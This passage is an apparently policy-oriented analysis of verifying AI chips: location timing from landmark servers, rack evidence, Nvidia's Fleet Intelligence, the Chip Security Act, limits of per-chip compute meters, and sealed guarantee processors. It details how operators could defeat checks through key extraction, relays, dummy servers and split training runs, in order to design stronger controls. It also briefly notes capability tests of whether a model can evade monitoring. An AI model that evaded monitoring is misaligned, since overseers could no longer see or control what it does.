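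For chips that still report, a regulator could respond to a theft by requiring every listed GPU to prove by a deadline that it had canceled the old key, and by sending inspectors to find those that didn't. Smuggled chips, such as the 2,400 that passed through Malaysia, won't provide that proof. If firmware limits were the only control left on them, a leaked firmware key would permanently remove that control.

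## How can evidence reach from the server to the rack and the building?

A verifier that accepts every report from the server at site S still learns little about the machines around the server and nothing certain about its physical address. Signed evidence can cover part of the rack, but evidence of the address has to come from timing measurements or from people.

### The rack as one machine

In many data centers, a rack holds independent servers, so checking the rack means checking each server. But Nvidia's NVL72 rack works as a single machine. Its 72 GPUs sit in 18 compute trays, which are flat servers with four GPUs and two CPUs each, and NVLink switches in nine more trays connect the GPUs.

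As in a single server, the GPUs, CPUs and switches can sign reports, while the power supplies, cooling and cables can't. The reports can show that the parts are genuine, but not that they share a rack. A switch's report describes its own firmware, not which GPUs are plugged into it. The list of connected GPUs normally comes from the software that configures the switches, which the operator runs. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence has the same weakness. According to Nvidia, the service checks signed evidence from individual GPUs, but a program on the host collects its data on NVLink and the network.

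Nvidia or the company that assembled the rack could also supply a list of its parts, which would be accurate until a technician replaced a tray. Another option is for the GPUs to identify each other. They need shared keys to encrypt NVLink traffic, and if each GPU checked its neighbors' certificates while agreeing on those keys, it could sign a list of its neighbors. A verifier would then depend on the GPUs' firmware and keys, but not on the host or the switch software.

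The speed of the links also allows a physical check. A Blackwell GPU can send about 900 gigabytes a second over NVLink. Carrying that much between buildings would take 18 optical links of 400 gigabits a second for each GPU, or almost 1,300 for a rack. If the GPUs passed a timed test that required them to exchange data at full speed, that would be good evidence that they were close together, provided they ran the test program as written.

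Innocent faults matter more in a rack than in a server. If 1% of GPUs fail to report at any moment, about 8% of eight-GPU servers are missing at least one report, compared with about 52% of NVL72 racks, which have 72 GPUs each (1 − 0.99⁷²).

Knowing which parts make up a rack also doesn't show where the rack is. An operator could move a complete NVL72 to another country and reconnect it, and every signature and list of neighbors would still match.

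### One millisecond

A GPU has sensors for temperature, voltage and power, but none of them shows where the GPU is. Adding a satellite receiver wouldn't help much, because satellite signals barely reach the inside of a data center and an operator could broadcast false ones there.

The usual substitute is to time a signed reply. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, judged this the most promising approach, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on H100s. Suppose a server at a known location, called a landmark, sends a challenge to a GPU and gets the reply 1 millisecond later. Light travels about 200 kilometers through glass fiber in a millisecond, and the message had to go out and back, so the GPU is at most 100 kilometers away.

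That figure is stricter than the 150 kilometers per millisecond of round-trip time that follows from the speed of light in a vacuum. It is fair for ordinary internet connections, but an operator could build a microwave link or lay hollow fiber, where signals travel at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, so a regulator who expects cheating should use 150.

An operator who delays that reply by another 9 milliseconds makes the GPU look as if it might be 1,000 kilometers away. As Alpay and Alpay point out, a slow reply therefore doesn't show that the chip is outside a forbidden region. A workable rule would require each chip to reply quickly to a landmark in permitted territory, and would treat any chip that doesn't as unaccounted for.

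Timing locates a machine more precisely when a landmark is nearby. In one test, Alpay and Alpay timed a machine in Sofia from 30 landmarks, and the tightest bound placed it within 3,168 kilometers of a landmark. That excluded nine distant cities but not Reykjavik. In a denser set of landmarks, the nearest one received a reply from a B200 in 0.79 milliseconds, which placed the B200 within 79 kilometers of that landmark. A V100 was farther from any landmark, and its best bound was 298 kilometers.

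Other estimates of location accuracy are similar. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports a tracking mandate, gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports a Georgetown research center's estimate of 20 miles at best, which is too coarse to tell neighboring data centers apart. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy worldwide. Combining delays from several landmarks can be more precise than using a single bound, but an operator may be able to shift the estimate by delaying some replies more than others.

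The time a GPU takes to sign also loosens the distance bound, by at least 1,000 kilometers if signing takes 10 milliseconds. The verifier can't safely subtract that time, because an operator who had extracted the key could sign on a faster computer and use the saved time to answer from farther away. Distance-bounding protocols avoid this problem by keeping signing out of the timed exchange. The chip picks a secret random number and signs a hash of it beforehand. When the challenge arrives, the chip combines it with the secret number, which takes almost no time, and signs the whole exchange afterwards.

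### Which device answered?

Timing a reply measures the distance to whatever device produced it. If an operator extracts a GPU's key, it can put the key on a laptop in Singapore and run the GPU in Shenzhen. A verifier near the laptop would receive a reply within a millisecond, with a valid signature made with the GPU's key. Tee and Happel propose identifying the chip by its physical characteristics instead, and report up to 100% accuracy in small tests (*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*).

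Relaying the challenge to the real GPU in Shenzhen would add delay. A relay still works if the verifier times the host's reply instead of the GPU's, or if it accepts a reply from any genuine GPU, since an honest GPU near the landmark can then answer in place of the missing one.

Alpay and Alpay argue that their timing fingerprint closes this gap, since a stand-in can't reproduce the original GPU's pattern of memory delays. But their network test timed connections to an open port on the rented machine that held the B200, and a separate program collected the fingerprint. A single sweep of the B200's memory took about 2.5 seconds, far longer than the milliseconds timed in the network test. A hash joins the two results in one certificate, but it can't show that they came from the same place. A machine near the landmark could answer the network probes while a GPU in another country supplied the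 fingerprint. To prevent this, the GPU would have to produce something within those milliseconds that no other device could. A secret key can do that, so the method again depends on keeping the key inside the chip.

### Inspectors, labels and seals

An inspector can confirm an address directly, but has to identify the chips as well as count them. According to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*, defendants in one US smuggling case allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels from one machine to another. Reading serial numbers off the labels would not have exposed the dummies.

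A better check is to have the GPUs sign a fresh random number while the inspector is there, and to compare the public keys with the registry. The operator's network could pass the number to a GPU elsewhere to be signed, so the inspector should also pick some modules at random and test them in a machine the regulator brought. The sample can be small. If 100 of a site's 1,250 servers are dummies, an inspector who tests 36 servers at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one.

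An inspection result holds only for the day of the visit. The Malaysian smuggler passed an inspection and then shipped the chips. Tamper-evident seals can extend the result beyond that day. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, records the random scratches inside its metal seals before use and compares them when it collects the seals, so that nobody can substitute a copy undetected. An unbroken seal joining a GPU tray to its rack would show that the tray had stayed there since the last visit.

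AI servers need frequent repairs, however, and technicians would break a seal on the lid each time. Sealing each tray as a unit would be more practical, if the operator agreed to swap whole trays and keep the old ones for the inspector. A broken seal also goes unnoticed until someone comes back to check it. An electronic seal could report its condition every day, but its signing key would need protection.

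Investigators can also track the shipment instead of the chip. I-Connect007 reports that, according to people in the server supply chain, Dell and Supermicro shipments have contained hidden trackers, usually in the packaging and in one 2024 case inside the servers. These trackers don't rely on the GPU's key or the operator's software, but those in the packaging stop being useful once someone throws it away.

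### Tying a machine to a building

AMD's and Intel's ownership schemes and Proof of Cloud's witnesses can show who owns or controls a confidential machine. To show which building the machine is in, someone has to record its identity on site, and there has to be a way to detect when it leaves.

A regulator could install its own landmark inside site S. Timing over such short distances would bound the responder's location much more tightly. A reply within 10 microseconds would put the responder within 1.5 kilometers, even if the signal traveled at the speed of light. The GPUs would need to support the fast reply of a distance-bounding protocol, because an ordinary signature would take far too long.

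The operator could then move the landmark together with the servers, so the regulator would have to seal it to the building's structure and also time its responses from landmarks outside. The outside landmarks would show the region, the inspector's record and seal would give the address, and the inside landmark would show that the GPUs were still near it. An extracted GPU key would defeat only the evidence from the inside landmark, but that evidence connects the chips to the building.

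### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the closest thing in use to evidence at the level of a data center. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor their own machines, and made it generally available in 2026. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each GPU server. The agent collects data on the host, the GPUs, NVLink and the network, and streams it to Nvidia's cloud service, where the customer can see its fleet grouped by location. The agent can't change the host's configuration, and Nvidia publishes its source code so that customers can check what it collects.

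The agent also requests signed measurements from each GPU once a day or on demand, and Nvidia's attestation service verifies them. Nvidia supports this check only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The monitoring service covers H100s and H200s without it, although those GPUs can also sign reports.

| Information | Where it comes from | What a regulator would have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and firmware of a Blackwell or Rubin GPU | The GPU's signed report | The GPU's key, and Nvidia's certificates, reference values and verification service |
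| Inventory of H100s and H200s | The agent | The operator's host |
| Power, temperature, NVLink and network data | The agent | The operator's host, and the parts that supply the readings |
| Location | The group in which the customer enrolled the server, and reportedly message delays | The customer's enrollment, and whichever device answered |

The evidence about location is the least clear. Nvidia's description doesn't explain how the service would verify an address. EconoTimes reports that the service combines the agent's readings with communication delays, but not whether the GPU or the agent sends the timed reply. If the agent sends it, an operator could leave a server in Malaysia, send the GPU to China, and have a modified agent forward the daily request to the GPU. The GPU would return a genuine report with the right identity, and the service would place it in Malaysia. If Nvidia timed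 the GPU's signature instead, the extra delay from the round trip to China would be detectable.

Nvidia has made the tool compulsory in steps. On November 6, 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that computing providers in the region had to join the program to become official Nvidia partners. On November 30, Nvidia announced the wider requirement for neoclouds outside the United States. The requirement is meant to let them verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Nvidia also said it would continue its own checks at customers' sites after delivery.

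Nvidia made the announcement the day before its chief executive faced questions in Congress, amid reports that its most advanced chips had reached China. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of the announcement as a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls. The bureau had just begun requiring licenses for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. A sales executive at a reseller with a Malaysian office called the new rules "another hurdle", but told Martin that the firm would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval.

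Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date, no list of covered models, and no consequence for a company that refuses. The missing consequence matters most, because smuggled GPUs are the most likely to stop reporting. If 1% of the 100,000 GPUs now covered were faulty, about 1,000 would fail to report on any given day, scattered over many sites. The 2,400 chips that left Malaysia would have stopped reporting together, which an analyst could hardly miss. But a rule for neoclouds would have covered those chips only if the smuggler's shell company had enrolled.

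### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would put such checks into law. The June 2026 version, which a Michigan congressman proposed adding to the House defense bill in Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), lists four kinds of security mechanism:

- Periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination.
- Periodic attestations that every chip is accounted for. Here the word means a statement by a company, not by a chip. The company must be American, a subsidiary of an American company, or one that the Commerce Department finds reliable. An American company must also show that it keeps continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal.
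- Location pings, timed from a trusted landmark server.
- Any other mechanism, or combination, that demonstrates "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

The department would choose among them and could set different requirements for different regions and companies. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says one reason to keep audits on the list is that some data centers have no outside connection and so can't answer pings.

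The June text also limits what the department can demand. The department may not be directed to require a location mechanism that needs physical changes to the hardware, or anything like a kill switch. Pings would therefore depend on the keys and firmware of existing GPUs, with no new protection against an operator who opens the chip. The definition of covered chips leaves out CPUs and network switch chips. A server with GPUs would presumably still be covered, but the department couldn't demand a mechanism for CPUs or switch chips in their own right, even though evidence about a server or a rack depends on them.

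The text became weaker in one respect after the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it. The committee's version, as Rehman quotes it, required the department to write a rule for reporting to it any chips that the mechanisms couldn't confirm. In the June version, the rule "may include" such reporting. Without that reporting, a company could have a working mechanism and not disclose which chips it failed to confirm.

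The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced on March 26 that it had approved the Chip Security Act (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). American Compass, a think tank, gives the vote as 42 to 0. By mid-July, senators planned to include the bill in their version of the annual defense bill, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item from the Office of Senator Jim Banks. On December 3, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). An advocate quoted in Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026) put the odds that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass at up to 65%.

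The Semiconductor Industry Association's complaint that tracking is untested and may be infeasible is partly right. Landmark timing works on H100s, and a former Intel firmware engineer quoted by AI Frontiers thinks Nvidia could add it with a modest firmware update. According to Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, Nvidia privately agreed that it could comply, though Newsroom America notes that it put nothing in writing. This evidence suggests that chips can report their location when the operator cooperates, but the published tests don't include an operator trying to defeat the system. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require advanced GPUs to have a license to operate.

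Rehman, who writes as a layperson, criticizes the act for requiring too little. Any one of the four mechanisms is enough, and "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, so an operator could prepare for them. Nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits alongside scheduled ones for this reason. To catch smuggling, inspectors only have to give less notice than an operator would need to bring the chips back. An operator who had sent 2,400 GPUs to China might retrieve them in two weeks, but is unlikely to do so in a day. Short notice works only if inspectors check the chips' identities, because an operator can borrow other GPUs or build dummies much faster.

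Rehman also objects to the deadlines. An earlier draft gave the department 180 days to require a first mechanism, and the current one gives it a year. Stronger mechanisms, including methods that resist tampering, could take up to four years, and the department would not have to require them.

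## Why do limits on single chips not add up to a limit on a cluster?

Suppose every check on the server at site S has succeeded. Its eight GPUs are genuine, they stand where the operator claims, their firmware contains an accurate meter, and nobody has stolen a key. A regulator still couldn't enforce a limit on training runs with their reports, even after adding the reports from every other GPU in the building. The argument has five steps:

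1. The rule limits the number of operations in one training run.
2. A large run's total is the sum of the work that a particular set of chips did for it over a particular period.
3. A chip's meter covers only that chip's own work.
4. The same meter readings can therefore come from one large run or from many small ones.
5. A regulator that has only the readings can't tell whether anyone broke the rule.

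If chip *i* performs *xᵢ* operations and *R* is the set of chips in the run, the run's total is the sum of *xᵢ* over *R*. The reports include every *xᵢ* but don't identify which chips are in *R*.

In training, an H100 spends much of its time waiting for data and for other chips, so it runs well below its peak of 10^15 operations a second. If it achieves 40% of that peak, it performs about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). A run of 10^26 operations would therefore occupy about 29,000 chips for 100 days. If 29,000 researchers at different universities each ran an unrelated job on one H100 for the same 100 days, each chip's meter would show the same 3.5 × 10^21 operations as in the single large run.

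The third step needs a qualification, because an H100 also counts the traffic on its NVLink and PCIe connections. Heavy, regular traffic suggests that a chip is working with others. Ansari cites classifiers that distinguished AI training from other jobs with 95% accuracy, using signs such as power draw and network traffic. The classifiers identify the kind of job, but not whether two chips are working on the same one. Their accuracy also falls when a developer spreads training over several providers, and nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work.

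### When the sum is enough

Adding up the readings from all of an operator's meters gives an upper limit on the computation it has done. An operator with 1,000 H100s would need about eight years to perform 10^26 operations, so a regulator with a complete inventory could clear it this way, as long as the operator wasn't working with anyone else. An operator with a million H100s performs about 3.5 × 10^27 operations in 100 days, enough for 34 runs of 10^26, so the regulator couldn't clear it from the total.

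A hard cap on each chip has the same problem. To guarantee that a million chips can't jointly exceed 10^26 operations in a year, each chip would have to stop after 10^20, which it would reach in less than three days. Nobody would buy chips with that cap. A cap high enough to keep the chips useful would let a million of them exceed 10^26 together.

### What a cluster limit needs

A regulator needs to establish which chips worked together. Suppose a cloud company attributes its 29,000 chips to 29 customers with 1,000 chips each. Each customer's total is 3.5 × 10^24 operations, well under the European threshold of 10^25. If the 29 customers are fronts for one developer doing a single training run, the real total is 10^26, even though every chip's reading is correct.

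The evidence also has to cover every chip. If a developer uses 29,000 chips but registers only 20,000, the reported total is 6.9 × 10^25 operations. Baker and colleagues divide this problem into accounting for all the work in known data centers and finding hidden data centers or scattered collections of chips. Reports from chips can help with the known data centers, but unreported chips send no reports. If the 2,400 chips smuggled through Malaysia were as fast as H100s, they could perform 10^25 operations in about four months.

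Double counting can make a total too high. Suppose each chip labels the data it sends with the number of operations used to produce it. Chip A does 10 units of work and sends the result to chips B and C. Each adds 5 units and sends its result to chip D, labeled 15. If D adds the labels, it gets 30, although A, B and C did only 20 units of work. Chips in a training run combine results at every step, so the error would multiply until a small lawful run appeared to break the limit.

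Double counting can also hide work. An operator that has to explain what all its chips were doing could submit the records of one genuine job twice, using the second copy to cover for chips that were working on something secret.

Finally, the regulator needs to link computation done at different times and sites. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a developer reporting one long run as many shorter ones, each starting from the model the last one produced. Twelve such runs of 8.3 × 10^24 operations total about 10^26, but each is below the European threshold. The developer could also rent 2,400 chips from each of 12 cloud companies. Ansari notes that cloud companies already record chip-hours and network layouts for billing, but each company's records cover only its own machines.

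Training at several sites isn't suspicious in itself, since a developer may do it to get around limits on the local power supply. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites a 2025 analysis which found that a developer could do this by joining 23 large data centers with 4,800 kilometers of fiber.

### Fixed sets of chips

In the fixed-set proposal, manufacturers would give a group of chips shared keys at the factory, and each chip would accept high-speed traffic only from the others in its group. O'Gara and colleagues see encrypted links between components as a way to verify which chips are connected. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, suggest a maximum cluster size as a minimal rule for small-scale uses.

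A set of 256 H100s running nonstop at 40% of peak speed would need about 3 years to reach 10^25 operations and 31 years to reach 10^26. A regulator who cared only about 10^26 wouldn't have to add anything up, because no set of that size could reach that total within the useful life of its chips. Companies that lawfully train the largest models would need permission to connect more chips.

The sets can't be completely isolated, however, because they have to receive data and send out results, normally through the host at lower speed. The proposal assumes that these connections are too slow to join sets into a larger run. It also does nothing about chips sold before the rule, which would have no fixed partners.

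### Sampled records of training

Shavit's proposal uses the content of a chip's memory instead of a count. A model consists of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and each chip in a large run holds some of them. The scheme has four parts:

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware pauses the chip and hashes the weights in its memory. The chip stores the hash where its owner can't change it, and the owner keeps the weights themselves.
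2. The developer keeps a transcript of every run, containing the data in order, the settings, and copies of the weights saved along the way. It gives the regulator hashes of the transcript.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a directory of owners, check them for tampering, and read the stored hashes.
4. The developer has to produce the transcript that led to each hash. On a small cluster that both sides trust, the regulator repeats a few short stretches of the training to check that the transcript is real.

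One chip can be enough to expose a run, because its share of the weights depends on the data and settings of the whole run. This would show that the chip was part of the run without a list of which chips were connected. To link the parts of a divided run, Shavit requires every run to start from random weights that a short seed can reproduce. A developer who divided a long run into 12 would then have to explain why 11 of the parts started from weights that had already been trained. Developers often have good reasons to continue training an existing model, so a practical rule would have to let them attach the earlier run's transcript and add its operations to the total.

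Inspectors need to check few chips if the run uses a large share of the fleet. If a fraction *q* of the chips hold incriminating hashes, *n* random inspections find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If 29,000 of 100,000 chips hold them, seven inspections have about a 91% chance of finding one, and ten have a 97% chance. These figures assume that each chip saves a hash every 10 days on average. Only hashes from after the run passes the limit prove a violation, so Shavit guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the limit. A regulator worried about 10^26 operations would therefore set the limit at half that.

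Sampling works less well if the regulator inspects only some of the owners. Suppose 12 companies with 100,000 chips each contribute 2,400 to a shared run. Seven inspections at one company would have about a 16% chance of detecting the run. Shavit proposes treating all owners' chips as one pool, which is practical only for the largest runs. Shavit estimates that catching any run of about 10^25 operations among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take 232,000 inspections a year. About 230 inspectors could do that, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

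The scheme still lacks a proven method for checking transcripts, and researchers have published attacks that fool methods designed for an easier version of the problem. Firmware also has no simple way to tell AI jobs from other work that the chips run, such as climate models. Shavit therefore expects some chips to be exempt at first, so the guarantee would cover only the chips that their owner lets the regulator monitor. By 2023, companies had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features that the scheme requires.

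### Reports that travel with the data

Petrie and colleagues propose enclosing each chip in a tamper-proof case with a small extra processor that checks and signs what goes in and out. These devices could then authenticate each other and combine their individual reports into one claim, for example that a model took fewer than a given number of operations to train. The regulator would receive this claim but not the exact figure or any details of the training.

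To avoid double counting, the devices would have to pass on more than a running total. Each message could list every contributing device and its latest reading, and the receiver could keep the highest reading for each device. In the example with four chips, D would then record 10 for A, 5 for B and 5 for C, for the correct total of 20.

Linkage is harder because a model can leave the devices as an ordinary file. If the operator loads that file into another set of chips as a new starting model, the operation count restarts from zero. Petrie and colleagues suggest that devices could encrypt a model before it leaves, so that only approved devices can open it. The encrypted file could also carry the operation count, so that the operator could not remove the count without making the model unusable.

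The scheme covers only chips with the extra hardware, and no such chips exist yet. Even after manufacturers start to include it, a developer could train on older chips.

### Training over slow links

Until recently, the need for fast connections made a cluster easy to define. In ordinary training, chips exchange results after every step, so a slow link leaves them idle most of the time. With low-communication methods, each site trains its own copy of the model alone for many steps, then the sites exchange only the changes and average them. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), these methods often cut the exchanges by a factor of up to 500.

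The same paper noted that models trained this way scored lower than others of similar size, although it was unclear whether the gap would last. The 2026 results that Rahman describes are stronger. The training run for Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, spent 94.5% of its time on computing instead of waiting, and compressed the data exchanged by a factor of 146 with little loss of quality. Google researchers published a variant of the method that tolerates hardware failures and can mix different kinds of chip in one run.

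Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used such results to build a simulator. Its strictest test case was a treaty proposal by Scher and colleagues that would ban most training above 10^24 operations and require owners to register even small clusters. Rahman concludes that a well-funded developer could exceed that threshold, the European one and California's 10^26 by spreading a run over unregistered clusters, but that the cost would rise steeply with the size of the run.

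This result extrapolates beyond the published experiments, mostly with pessimistic assumptions, so real runs could do better than the simulated ones. The developer would also get a weaker model for its money, because copies of the model drift apart between exchanges and small clusters lack the memory for the largest models. Rahman estimates that a run that reached 10^26 operations this way would produce a model about as good as one trained with 2 × 10^25 operations in a single, well-planned cluster.

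These methods weaken fixed sets most, because fixed sets limit only fast connections. A regulator could limit slow connections too, but a set that may send out a finished model or serve customers can also send out compressed updates. Evidence that 29,000 chips are in one building also becomes less useful, because the chips in a run no longer have to be near each other.

Shavit's scheme should hold up better, and Shavit says it applies to runs split among data centers as long as each uses monitored chips. The weights at one site would contain averages received from the others, so a transcript of that site's training alone couldn't account for them. Combined reports don't depend on the speed of the links either, provided every chip in the run has the extra hardware. Both methods still fail if the developer's chips are missing from the directory, and chips are easier to hide when they don't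 have to be in one large building with a conspicuous power supply.

Most of Rahman's countermeasures are ways to find those chips, such as tracking chips, rewarding or protecting whistleblowers, and examining companies' accounts for unexplained purchases. Rahman also wants registration to depend on a cluster's total memory as well as its speed, because memory limits the size of the model a site can hold.

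### Most Claude models fall below the line

A limit on a cluster also has to be set at the right level. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan (2026) published the company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and some of the models below that level advanced the state of the art. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms.

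California's SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety information and report incidents, applies above 10^26 operations. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that most of the year's Claude models were trained with less compute than that, so even a perfect count of every run would have left them below the threshold. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June, according to the article. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said this would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

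Lowering the threshold makes each earlier problem larger. The table uses the same assumptions as before, and its last column counts only hashes from the second half of each run.

| Size of run | Who uses or proposes this threshold | H100s needed for 100 days | Runs that a million H100s could complete in 100 days | Random inspections for a 90% chance of finding one run among 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
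| 10^26 | California | 29,000 | 34 | 7 |
| 10^25 | European Union; Anthropic's proposal | 2,900 | 345 | 79 |
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues | 290 | 3,456 | 800 |

At 10^25, the run also fits more easily into a hidden site or a few rented clusters. A regulator would have to examine many more lawful jobs to find it.

The disclosure also affects what counts as one run. After the main training, called pretraining, developers improve a model with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining results, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A meter that stopped at the end of pretraining would not count the work behind those gains. Rahman adds that reinforcement learning is easier to spread over distant sites than pretraining. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum thread,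 Anthropic has clarified that its figures include reinforcement learning.

backslashN called the news bad for international agreements that rely on verifying computing power, since a smaller run is easier to hide. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the statement covers "most" models, so the strongest may have used more. Nesov also argued that the effect on verification depends on how many operations the more dangerous capabilities require. Anthropic's statement doesn't settle that, because it gives no figure for any particular model.

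Kaplan doesn't want to rely on any single measure. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic's proposal combines tests of a finished model's abilities, including whether it can evade monitoring, with estimates of how much AI contributes to developing new systems. Independent evaluators would have access to the laboratories' internal processes. The signed reports from GPUs contain none of this information, so a regulator would have to get it from the developer.

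## Can the chain of trust be shortened instead?

Most of the attacks on the claim about site S went through parts around the GPU, such as the host's memory, the driver and the BMC. A chip designer could put the checks, the keys and the physical protection in one small unit and treat everything outside it as hostile, instead of verifying each of those parts. A regulator would then have fewer parts to trust and could examine each one more closely.

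The shortest chain would contain no trusted hardware. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can show mathematically that a computation followed a rule without revealing its data. Such proofs still require far too much computation for AI, according to IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, a think tank paper that argues for adding new hardware to chips.

### A small processor in a sealed box

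The most detailed design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. The researcher David Dalrymple developed the original concept, and an early version appeared in an August 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*. Petrie and colleagues later wrote an overview for ARIA, a British government research agency. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) works out the engineering, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) works out how treaties could use the design.

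Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a much smaller chip, the guarantee processor, which holds the signing keys and has its own clock. Its makers could publish its whole design, because it contains none of an AI chip's trade secrets. In the strongest version, everything entering or leaving the AI chip has to pass through the guarantee processor. A job might run like this:

1. The developer's software declares each operation, for example "multiply these two blocks of numbers".
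2. The guarantee processor recomputes a random sample of the results to check that the AI chip did what the software declared. To keep up with one of the 192 main processing units on a Blackwell GPU, it would need about 1/192 of the GPU's power.
3. It adds the work to a running log and compares the log with the rules it enforces.
4. If the job complies, it encrypts the output for approved recipients and can sign a statement of compliance. Otherwise it can stop the job.

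The guarantee processor also controls which chips work together. Before a job starts, it reads a list of the devices in the cluster, looks up their public keys, and sends each approved device a key for decrypting its traffic. The list could require approval from an outside authority first. The cluster's membership then doesn't depend on what the host or the network switches report. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take about 3% of the chip's computing power.

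A developer could still reset the count of operations by reloading a saved model. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the processor accept large files from outside only if an auditor has examined them or they are several months old. With a limit of 10^26 operations and a three-month wait, a developer who chained ten runs to reach 10^27 would need more than two years.

The enclosure has to detect when somebody opens it. A mesh of fine conductors in its walls would change its electrical properties if anyone cut or drilled through it, and other sensors would detect lasers, radiation and abnormal voltages. A battery would keep the sensors running while the server is unplugged. If the sensors detected a break-in, the enclosure would erase the keys and could also destroy the AI chip, for example by discharging capacitors through it.

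Cooling complicates this, because a B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to get out through the walls. Repairs are also a problem, because hardware fails often. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of a Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta traced 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware faults. An enclosure around a whole server or rack is easier to design than one around a single chip, but it would need spare chips inside, because nobody should open it for a repair.

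### Who can change the rules

The rules are software, so someone has to be able to update them. If only the owner can, the device can prove which rules it followed but can't force the owner to keep them. An owner could commit its devices to a set of rules that even the owner can't remove for a fixed period. At the other extreme, devices would accept new rules only with signatures from a quorum of states.

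An operator could avoid a new rule by not installing it, so Aarne and Petrie propose that each version expire, perhaps after three months. If every state had to sign the next version, any one of them could shut down everyone's chips by refusing, so Aarne and Petrie would let a majority extend the old version. But a government could then publicly sign a strict new rule while secretly signing an extension of the old one for its own data centers. It would need accomplices to reach a majority, though with three signatories one is enough. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each state's signing key in a device that cannot sign conflicting updates, and leave the details to further research.

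### What leaves the chain and what joins it

| Dependency | With the sealed design | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Host CPU and driver | Removed for evidence about the work | The guarantee processor checks the work itself, though the host can still withhold reports |
| BMC | Mostly removed | It can cut the power, but it can't alter readings taken inside the enclosure |
| Cables and switches between GPUs | Removed, unless the switches also compute | They carry only encrypted data |
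| Factories and suppliers | Kept | A flaw planted during manufacture arrives inside the box |
| Device and update keys | Kept | Whoever steals them can invent devices or change the rules |
| Registry and inspectors | Kept | Somebody has to find missing chips and look for tampering |
| Enclosure and clock | Added | The guarantee fails if someone opens the box unnoticed or sets back the clock |
| Rule-checking code and the states that approve it | Added | A mistake or an abuse reaches every device |

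The quickest version to build removes less of the chain of trust. Petrie and Aarne think outside engineers could turn a server's network card into the guarantee processor without redesigning the GPU. But such a card mainly handles traffic between servers, while the host sends its commands to the GPU over PCIe. The card would have to read the GPU's memory over PCIe, and they concede that a sophisticated operator might falsify those reads.

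Aarne and Petrie propose guarding the factories with resident observers, random assignment of devices to customers, and destructive examination of one device in 1,000. If an attacker slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the chance that at least one would be sampled is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. For 100 altered devices, it is under 10%. Those odds may be tolerable for a limit on large training runs, but a single compromised device could be enough to leak a model.

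A shorter chain is also safer only if its remaining links are strong. If a chain depends on five independent assumptions, each 95% likely to hold, cutting it to three raises the chance that all of them hold from 77% to 86%. But if one of the three is that an enclosure will resist the operator, and that is only 80% likely, the chance is 72%, lower than for the longer chain.

### Three smaller steps

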